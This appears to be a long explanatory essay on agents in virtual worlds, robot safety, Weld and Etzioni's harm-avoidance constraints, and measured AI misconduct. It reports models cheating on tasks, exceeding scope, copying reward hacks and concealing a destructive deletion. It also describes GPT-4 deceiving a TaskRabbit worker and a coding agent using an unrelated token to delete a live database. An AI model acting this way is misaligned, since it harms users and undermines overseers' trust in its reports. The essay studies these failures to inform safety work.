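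In August 2026 SIMA 2 was still DeepMind's current version, but other groups have since published stronger results on Minecraft from the screen. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, trained two models on 16.4 hours of recordings from 172 games. They then had the models practise in sixteen simple synthetic worlds built to exercise skills that many games share, such as aiming, fighting, driving and finding a way around. The worlds varied in colours, camera angle, layout and how strongly the controls responded. Neither model practised in Minecraft itself during this second stage. The test was 300 Minecraft tasks with eight attempts at each:

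| Agent | Combat | Harvesting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameScaling-27B, the best earlier agent tested | 28.0% | 13.9% | 23.3% |
| Smaller Player-1 model, recordings only | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Smaller Player-1 model, after the synthetic worlds | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |
| Larger Player-1 model, recordings only | 30.3% | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| Larger Player-1 model, after the synthetic worlds | 55.6% | 12.0% | 41.0% |

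The overall gain is impressive, but nearly all of it is in combat. Seven of the sixteen synthetic worlds gave practice in fighting or aiming, and none gave practice in mining or chopping wood. Both models remained behind the best earlier agent at harvesting. Practice in one virtual world carried over to another, but mainly where both required the same movements.

Agents that work from the screen also still have trouble completing tasks. *GameWorld*, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games, measures progress as well as success. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that agents often get closer to the goal without reaching it, even though the game pauses while they decide what to do. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, for example, the earlier agent NitroGen averaged 23 per cent of the possible progress but completed only 9 per cent of the tasks.

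### Whether action in a virtual world is real

Suppose an agent gathering wood on a shared Minecraft server takes apart a house that another player spent weeks building. The player will be upset, but philosophers disagree about whether the agent has destroyed anything.

David Chalmers argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) that events in virtual worlds really happen. His main argument concerns causes. A virtual axe can break a virtual door, and the broken door can make the person who built it angry, so the axe and door must have the power to cause these effects. The things in the computer that have that power are data structures. The axe and door are therefore data structures, which are as real as anything else on a disk, and breaking the door is a real event in which one data structure changes another. Chalmers thinks only some virtual things are genuine examples of what they look like.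 A virtual calculator is a calculator because it calculates, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten.

Foner explains that some old MUDs charged players game money for building because every object took up space in the server's database. Unlimited building had ruined some MUDs that shared a machine with other users, who resented the competition for disk space.

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, among others, reply that virtual objects are fictions. They build on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a child who rocks a doll uses it as a prop to imagine a baby. On their view, the record in the database is a prop that lets players imagine a house. Destroying the house really changes the record, but the destruction happens only in the story.

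Velleman accepts that someone who says "I got dressed" in Second Life, an online world, has not literally put on clothes, because neither the clothes nor the body exists. But he denies that the person's agency is also fictional, because the person really did decide to do something and did it.

The fictional account fits software agents less well than people. A person at a keyboard may imagine being a wizard, but we need not suppose that the four Minecraft agents imagined anything when they wrote a program to break a block. Their programs changed records on a server, as Rodney's commands changed files. A defender of the account could answer that the house's owner was still taking part in a story, even if the agent was not.

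The two views lead to nearly the same conclusion about the demolished house. Chalmers would say that the player lost a real digital object. McDonnell and Wildman can say that the player lost weeks of work, the use of a prop they cared about and any money they had spent on it. In 2012 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld theft convictions against two youths who had forced a boy to hand over an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. It accepted that the boy's time and effort had given the items value to him. The court did not need to settle the philosophical question of what virtual objects are, and safety engineers don't need to either.

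Whether an action is acceptable depends more on what the players have agreed to than on what the game's commands permit. Destroying a rival's ship is ordinary play in a war game, but the same kind of change to the same kind of record is vandalism on a server where people have agreed to build together. The commands permit both, so an agent can't use them to tell the two apart.

### Whether skill carries over to robots

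Agents could learn to handle real objects in virtual worlds, without the cost of recording robots at work, if the skills they learned there carried over to physical robots. Walking skills largely do carry over. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross uneven ground in about twenty minutes. They simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor, so the copies together got several weeks of practice in that time. They pushed the copies about and moved each one to harder ground as it improved. The resulting controller then worked on the real robot.

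Walking may suit simulation because a legged robot can correct itself at every step. An error in the simulated friction then acts much like a slippery patch of ground, which the controller has to cope with anyway. Simulation errors cause more trouble when a robot handles objects. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The simulator treated every object as rigid, so it could not reproduce the soft rubber fingertips or the stretching tendons. The controller averaged about 43 turns in a row in simulation, where a trial stopped at 50, but about 19 on the real hand.

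OpenAI got even that far only by randomly varying friction, weight and delay in the simulation, so that the controller trained on many slightly different versions. Without this variation, the controller averaged about one turn on the real hand. The method helps when real conditions fall within the simulated range, but it can't prepare the controller for an effect that no version includes, such as rubber squashing.

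Training in simulation also tends to produce specialized controllers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* credits it with agile walking and whole-body control of humanoids, but notes that each controller remains tied to particular tasks and a particular body. General game-playing agents adapt to more tasks and settings but lack these physical skills. SIMA 2, for example, can follow an unfamiliar instruction in an unfamiliar place, but it has never had to balance or judge how hard to grip.

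Researchers have recently tried to give agents more varied practice by generating new worlds. Genie 3, another DeepMind model, produces a realistic-looking scene from a description and updates it as the agent presses keys. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practise tasks in generated towns, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it on tasks in generated countryside, such as finding a red mushroom. It improved on most of the countryside tasks, which it had not practised. This is good evidence that skill at navigating by sight carries over between very different scenes, though a Gemini model again scored the results.

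SIMA 2's results in generated worlds are weak evidence about robots. The tasks were mostly about navigation, and SIMA 2 moved by pressing keys, so nothing depended on weight or grip. A generated world can also look realistic while getting forces wrong. The team presents the control of real robots as a future possibility and reports no test of it. Togelius says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". It is harder for the reasons that the robot hand failed, and presumably easier because real objects behave consistently, while every game has its own menus and rules.

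For now, virtual practice seems most useful to robots for balance and navigation. Detailed physical simulations can train the controllers that keep a robot upright, and varied game-like worlds can help the model that decides where it goes. Neither yet provides much practice in handling soft or slippery objects.

### Good conduct in a world that resets

An agent in a virtual world learns which actions go unpunished as well as how to perform tasks. The Minecraft agents could die 605 times and continue because their characters came back, and an agent judged only on killing the dragon has no reason to avoid dying. In Ouyang and colleagues' combat worlds, a model earned a point for each hit or kill and lost half a point for taking damage. If aim carries over from these arenas to Minecraft, a readiness to attack might carry over as well. The Minecraft scores would not show this, since the combat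 tasks reward attacking.

Bad conduct in a private copy of a virtual world is more informative than good conduct. If an agent takes apart another player's building for its wood despite instructions to leave such buildings alone, its developers learn something important without harming anyone. If it leaves the building standing, they learn that it can recognise a building and follow the instruction under those conditions. They still don't know what it would do if the building stood between it and its goal, or if another player told it that the owner had left for good.

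A private copy of a virtual world also leaves out its people. An offline version of Julia's world would not have included Barry, whom Julia misled, or anyone who could warn him. Simulated players can partly replace real ones, but their designers decide how they react. Brooks found the same weakness in simulated rooms.

DeepMind takes account of this difference in its plans for EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a plan to start the research in an offline copy of the game, separate from live players. The research would then move to EVE Frontier, a related game, to study how people and agents can coexist in a lasting world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only "when capabilities are mature".

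The middle stage, EVE Frontier, is the most valuable because it is the first in which an agent's mistakes would harm other people. A record of how the agent had treated other players there, including those who stood in its way, would be a better condition for moving on to EVE Online than the maturity of its capabilities. Players run EVE Online's economy, and an agent skilled enough to trade well in it would also be skilled enough to ruin people who had spent years building up their holdings.

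## Telling an unsupervised agent what it must not do

Anyone who releases an agent among other people, in a game or on a live network, will want to tell it beforehand what it must not do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, used a robot and a softbot to show why this is hard. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves its steamroller standing on a busy highway, among lumps of tar and spilled oil. The softbot, ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent, does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. Both agents carried out their orders, but neither order mentioned the harm that resulted.

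The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. It ranks above the Second Law, which requires obedience. Weld and Etzioni wanted to express part of the First Law in a form that a planning program could check. They called their method an illustration rather than the right way to build agents.

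### Finding out and making true

Etzioni's group had already met a simpler version of the problem in Rodney. When asked to find a file named "core-dump", Rodney could have given that name to somebody's paper, which the "find-out" label was meant to prevent. Etzioni and colleagues explain that people use such a description to pick out a particular object, so an agent that changes a different object to fit the description has made a mistake.

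A coding agent could make the same mistake today. If someone asks it to find out whether a program passes its tests, it could edit the tests until they pass, changing what it was only asked to check.

Etzioni and colleagues also give an example of the "hands-off" label, a constraint that stops Rodney from deleting any file. It would have saved the irreplaceable documents, but it would also protect every stale temporary file and every file with three backups. A softbot under this constraint could still compress files or move them elsewhere.

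### Safe plans and tidy plans

Weld and Etzioni wanted prohibitions that could include conditions. Their constraint `dont-disturb` takes a logical sentence $C$, for example

$$\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}),$$

which means that $f$ is either on a backup tape or still a file on the disk. The variable $f$ can stand for anything. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the actions in a plan, $W_0$ a description of the world at the start, and $W_j$ a description of it after action $A_j$. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every step $j$ and every substitution $\theta$ of particular things for the variables,

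$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{, then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. The formula therefore requires that every instance of $C$ that was true when the agent received its order still be true after each step.

A `dont-disturb` constraint does not require the agent to repair violations that existed before it started. If the constraint protects a user's files from other readers and one file is already readable, the agent may leave it readable. This makes the constraints less ambitious, but any set of them is consistent, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. Rules about how the world should be can contradict each other, and no general procedure can detect every contradiction.

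Some changes are acceptable as long as they are temporary. A softbot searching old mail may have to uncompress files, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. For this Weld and Etzioni define `restore`. A plan with goal $G$ satisfies `restore(C)` if, for every substitution $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{, then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \lnot C\theta.$$

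Only the final state $W_n$ matters here, and the agent may leave $C$ false if the goal requires it. For example, if the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent should leave it uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above orders because it covers conditions too hazardous for the agent ever to cause. If a softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. They rank `restore` below orders because it expresses a background wish for tidiness, and someone who gives an order presumably wants it done even if that leaves a file uncompressed. Users therefore have to decide in advance which of their wishes are about safety. If someone uses `restore` for "back up before deleting", the softbot can ignore that wish whenever it conflicts with an order.

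### Four ways to deal with a harmful step

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Suppose it considers `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. The effect is $\lnot\text{isa}(\text{paper.tex}, \text{file})$, which violates the backup constraint exactly when $\lnot\text{written.to.tape}(\text{paper.tex})$ holds, meaning the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs.

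Weld and Etzioni work through the deletion. The pothole robot can use the same repairs if it has a suitable constraint, such as $\text{clear}(x) \lor \text{closed}(x)$, which means lane $x$ is either free of obstacles or closed to traffic. The lane is clear and open at the start, and the robot is considering driving its steamroller onto it.

| Repair | When it is available | Deleting `paper.tex` | Driving the steamroller onto the lane |
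|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not available, because the file exists | Not available, because the lane was clear |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Not available, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally | Not available, because a steamroller always blocks the lane it stands on |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true | Copy the paper to tape, then delete it | Close the lane, then drive onto it |
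| Refuse | Always | Keep the paper and look for space elsewhere | Stay off the lane and look for another way to fill the hole |

Confronting works for other actions that do harm only under certain conditions, because the agent can make sure those conditions don't hold. The UNIX command `mv` overwrites an existing file only if the new name is already in use, so a softbot can use it safely by choosing an unused name. A tar truck that leaks only when its valve is open is safe to drive with the valve shut.

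Taken literally, the rule for disavowing allows too much. Suppose the robot has closed the lane and filled the hole, and now considers reopening the lane with the steamroller still on it. The lane was open at the start, so the planner may disavow the effect of reopening it, and the plan then causes the accident that the constraint should have prevented. Likewise, a softbot could copy the paper to tape, delete the file and then wipe the tape, since the paper was not on tape at the start. Weld and Etzioni's definition forbids both plans. The rule would match the definition if the planner disavowed an effect only where the constraint was already broken at the start.

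`restore` requires a second planning phase. Once the planner has a safe plan, it goes through the actions again, lists what each one disturbed and adds goals to put those things back. It also checks the cleaning actions, because wiping a countertop can drop crumbs on a clean floor. But if two methods would achieve the original goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may already have chosen that one, and it then abandons the cleaning goal. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in practice, partly, they say, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

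They had considered more general methods. An agent could assign a value to every possible state of the world, but in the worst case it would have to examine every plan to find the best one. Or it could prove each action harmless before taking it, but they thought this would be far too slow. With constraints, the agent can accept any plan that passes, and checking an effect against a constraint takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

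### What the guarantee assumes

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the standard assumptions of planning research at the time: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, only the agent causes changes, and every action is indivisible and has predictable effects. They also require the description of each action to list everything it changes.

An agent on a network cannot have complete information, as the softbot builders knew from their work on Rodney. An agent in a street may not even be able to detect what a constraint refers to. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. A constraint about people is of little use to a machine that detects only heat, since it would mistake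 a warm engine for a person and miss somebody behind insulation.

Other people change things both in a file system and on a street. Suppose a softbot copies `paper.tex` to tape, the author then adds a chapter, and the softbot deletes the file. The record still shows a copy on tape, but the new chapter is gone. A file created while the softbot is working has even less protection, because the definition covers only what was true at the start. On a street, drivers ignore cones and the wind blows the cones over.

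Software actions have more predictable effects than physical ones. For example, `rm` does the same thing every time on one machine, unlike a steamroller on wet tar. But a connection can fail halfway through a transfer, and no description of `rm` lists the other programs that will stop working once a particular file is deleted. The assumptions may be close to true in a sandbox, but the first two fail on a live network, where the third sometimes fails too, and all of them fail on a street. *Beyond Asimov*, an article on applying Asimov's laws to real robots, gives similar reasons why the laws fail: robots have limited resources, their situations are uncertain and changing, and the agents around them pursue several goals at once. It proposes laws based on what people and robots can realistically do together, with each accountable to the other.

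### Preventing harm by other people

Asimov's robots must also prevent harm that they did not cause. Weld and Etzioni suggest adding a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers. A constraint with the agent's own name covers only what the agent does, but if it names a user, say Sam, the agent would also try to stop Sam from deleting unsaved work and would tidy up after Sam. A program that asks for confirmation before deleting all of someone's files already does a little of this.

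They doubted that it would work well. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might recompress files that Sam had opened on purpose, and it cannot easily tell when Sam has finished. They expected users to find such an agent very annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also neglect useful work because it was always looking for dangers to prevent. These are strong reasons to start with the narrower duty, but that duty leaves a gap for unsupervised agents. A softbot that notices someone else's program deleting the only copy of a database could carry on with its own task without violating any `dont-disturb` constraint.

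### Penalties for side effects

Weld and Etzioni's constraints cover only what somebody thought to write down. Later researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects that would work without a list. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed side effects among five practical problems in AI safety. Their example was a robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way. By then many agents learned from numerical rewards, so the natural remedy was to reduce the reward whenever the agent changed its environment too much.

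The difficulty is deciding what the penalty should compare the changed world with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested several options from 2018 onwards in small simulated worlds. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent can reduce the penalty by undoing what people do. In one example, it could stop a person from eating sushi because the sushi was uneaten at the start. `restore` has the same weakness when people are present. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened without the agent, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

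They also had to choose a measure of change. One of their measures adds up how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, $s'_t$ is the state used for comparison, and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large, while moving it brings almost no penalty. Alexander Turner and colleagues later penalized changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and found that this could work even when those goals were chosen at random.

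These methods improve on the 1994 approach because they need no list of forbidden acts. But nobody can list all the states of a company's network, and a general penalty is much the same whether a confidential memo reaches the right person or the wrong one, since neither delivery can be undone. Only someone who understands the memo can tell which delivery is harmful.

### Instructions in words

A foundation model has some of that understanding. Someone can write "don't delete anything we couldn't replace" in its prompt, and the model can recognize that a half-finished thesis is irreplaceable even though nobody has defined what counts as irreplaceable. Weld and Etzioni's planner could protect only what its descriptions mentioned.

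The model is not guaranteed to obey the rule. The 1994 planner checked every step before adding it, so it could not break the rule if its information was correct and the check was sound. A model has no such check unless engineers build one into the harness. It has to interpret the instruction, foresee what its command will do, and then comply. Tests in 2026 found many failures at the last stage.

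Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the behaviour of five models in cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

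Agents also break rules they understand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. In another case, a configuration error made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. It wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have refused once it ran out of permitted steps, though they admit it might instead search forever for a safe plan.

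### How much a stricter instruction helps

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how the wording of a prohibition affects cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three conditions: no rule against cheating, a short instruction to solve the task legitimately and not search the internet for the answer, and a long instruction that listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. He audited each of the 1,518 runs.

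Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so 37.1 per cent of their passes involved cheating. The strictest wording of the rule cut cheating by about three-quarters, from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, but they moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

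The instruction increased cheating in four models. This result is less certain than the overall fall because each model attempted each task only once under each condition. With 23 runs, one more case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

The move to another method is more troubling for anyone who relies on a written list of prohibitions, because the list can name only the shortcuts its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. Comparing a prompt that describes the shortcut with one that doesn't helps show whether an agent is following a specific rule or avoids cheating more generally. Unsupervised agents need to avoid cheating generally, because nobody is there to add a rule when they find a new shortcut.

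### How often agents cheat without being told not to

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported how often 20 models cheated on everyday tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

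| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The choice of model may affect safety more than the wording of its instructions, since Kouremetis's strictest wording reduced cheating about fourfold and the models here differ almost eightyfold. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks.

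Even a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent is high for an unsupervised agent. At that rate, an agent that completed a thousand tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them, and its owner would not know which. The true number would probably be lower, because a test of cheating has to offer opportunities to cheat and many ordinary tasks don't.

One of Gray Swan's examples is much like the disk case of 1994. Someone asked an agent to free space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers reuse to save time. Faisal reports that the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The old method might have done better if the cache recorded who was using each file. A `dont-disturb` constraint could have required every file to stay in place while anyone needed it, and the harness could have blocked the deletion whatever the model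 decided.

### When other agents change the rules

Weld and Etzioni saw other agents as a problem because they could change the files. The softbot's constraints were fixed, so other agents could not change which actions it ruled out. But a foundation model reads what other agents write, and this may change its behaviour.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat to "rejected", most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated.

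The effect also lasted when agents received a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. The second rate is also high, and the setting matters a lot here, since these agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

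A supervisor who marks a cheat as forbidden in the shared record may thus be teaching the other agents how to do it. Removing the cheat from the record before they read it would be safer. An engineer could also give each agent a separate record, but the agents would then lose the cooperation that the shared record was meant to support.

### Robots that follow written rules

Engineers have also given robots written rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a group of robots under a "robot constitution" inspired partly by Asimov. The rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

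A year later, Google DeepMind researchers published the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can recognize undesirable actions in situations drawn partly from hospital reports of injuries. A model's judgements agreed with people's in 84.3 per cent of cases when it used the best constitution, a set of rules that a program had generated and amended. Agreement was lower with rules written by people or with no rules. Even a robot that judges correctly may still fail because it does not see a child behind a door or its grip slips.

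Developers now also test obedience separately from judgement, at least for software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions, with separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and an automatic reviewer, and whether it resists a planted temptation during a difficult task. A robot controlled by the same model would need comparable tests in which the warning is a barrier or a person's raised hand.

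Engineers can put some rules for either kind of agent outside the model. A file system can block the deletion of anything without a backup, and a robot's controller can limit its speed and force. Such limits work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, as long as it can't change them. They are easiest to write for things a program can measure, such as whether a backup exists. A rule that the highway must be safe before the lane reopens is harder, because someone, or some reliable sensor, has to decide that the oil is gone.

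## What harm each kind can do, and whether it can be undone

Limits outside the model, such as a speed cap on a robot or a file system that blocks certain deletions, take work to build, so it makes sense to start where a mistake could do serious harm that nobody could repair. Both robots and software agents can do such harm. Many people assume the danger lies mainly with robots because they can crush a hand, and injury records give this view some support. But software agents can harm more people at once and can affect physical things without having a body. The damage they do is sometimes easy to repair and sometimes permanent.

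### Deaths and injuries from robots

A moving machine's kinetic energy is proportional to its mass and to the square of its speed. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has four times the energy it has at 25, and a pedestrian's body can absorb very little of it. A humanoid can also hurt someone by falling over, and Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one that is walking.

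The first death involving a robot in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when an arm that fetched parts struck a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the worker for another half hour (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

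Forty-one deaths in 26 years is fewer than two a year, in a country where roughly 5,000 people die at work in a typical year. Annual robot deaths also stayed about level while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, but Layne could not calculate a rate because he had no figures for how many robots American workplaces used or how long people spent near them.

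Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims to a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85 per cent of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Seventy-six claims involved permanent disability and one involved a death. Most of the injured workers presumably recovered, but the six who could never work again accounted for about half of the total cost.

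The Ohio claims also include injuries that a robot did not directly cause. About a fifth of them came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a machine, and in nearly a fifth the robot had no power. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the period, though again there is no rate per robot.

Other official records use different thresholds. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to the US safety regulator. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. These totals cannot be used to compare how dangerous robots are in the two countries.

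The harm a robot does should also be compared with the harm people would suffer doing the same work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes an analysis of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which having 1.34 more robots per thousand workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per hundred full-time workers, probably because robots took over some of the most dangerous tasks.

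Most robots in these records were conventional industrial machines. Driverless cars are a better test of agents because they choose their own actions among people who never agreed to work near them. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, based on 220 million miles driven to the end of March.

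Waymo's later data cover about 271 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. The data show 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, whoever was at fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the exact percentage is uncertain with so few crashes, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. The data don't show how the cars would do in places where Waymo has chosen not to drive.

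These records show that robots can do permanent harm, but not that replacing a person with a robot makes harm more likely. For driving, the best evidence suggests that it makes harm less likely.

### Programs that damage physical things

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that software can destroy machinery. It spread between Windows computers, partly on USB sticks, and reached the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. There it took over the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed and made them spin too fast and then too slowly, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that about a thousand centrifuges broke.

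Franklin and Graesser counted viruses as agents and would presumably have counted Stuxnet too. It sensed what equipment it had reached and acted on it over time without needing instructions from its makers. It infected roughly 100,000 computers but left nearly all of them undamaged because they were not connected to the equipment it targeted. It could have done far more harm if it had not checked for that equipment first.

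Software can also disrupt physical services without breaking anything. In December 2016, a program later named Industroyer opened circuit breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut off electricity to part of the city. Engineers restored it in about an hour. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry copied itself to computers in about 150 countries and locked their files. England's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result. Unlike an industrial arm, which can hurt only the people within its reach, a program that copies itself can harm people in many places on the same day.

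People wrote all three of these programs to do damage. An agent built on a foundation model could do similar harm by accident if it had access to the same controls and misunderstood its task. There is much less evidence about how often this happens, because most such agents are only a few years old.

### Effectors an agent can borrow

Daniel Weld, who wrote the 1994 paper on the First Law with Etzioni, discussed this risk in a lecture reported in Cornell University's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017). He expected AI systems to hurt people by accident, not out of malice. "Brains don't kill," he said, meaning that an AI system can do harm only through the effectors it controls. His examples were the power grid, stock trading and a humanlike hand, which he thought might be the most dangerous because it could eventually build anything else.

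Weld's examples include both software and robots, and the remark is useful because it focuses on what an agent can change. A small program connected to a power grid may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that can only edit a document. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Most of the trades stood because the people on the other side had traded in good faith.

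An agent without a body can also act in the physical world through other people's machines or labor. General-purpose models can already direct robot arms. With a payment account, an agent can order goods, and with an email or messaging account it can ask people to do things. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, while employees of Andon Labs, an AI testing company, did the physical work. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, the model stocked up on heavy metal cubes and sold many of them at a loss, though the damage was only financial.

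People can serve an agent's purposes without knowing it. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, with a researcher operating the site for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

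Hired people make a software agent safer when they understand what they are part of, because, unlike a motor, they can refuse to do anything dangerous. The TaskRabbit worker was suspicious and asked the right question, but got a false answer. If an agent divides a job among several people, each may see only a harmless part of it. An agent can also cause harm in this way without access to tools, because a person who believes what it writes can act on it. Weld's remark still holds only if effectors include anyone who might do what the agent asks.

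### A database deleted in nine seconds

Weld and Etzioni remarked that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and by number of actions this is probably still true. A coding agent spends most of its time reading files, running tests and making edits that can be undone from a version history. But when an agent issues thousands of commands, a single irreversible one can do serious damage.

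One such exception occurred on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when a credential didn't match. It looked for a way round the problem by itself and found, in an unrelated file, an access token, a key that lets a program send commands to a service.

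The agent used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent had assumed the command would affect only the practice copy, but it deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that it caused a 30-hour outage. Car rental companies could not see their bookings or customer records.

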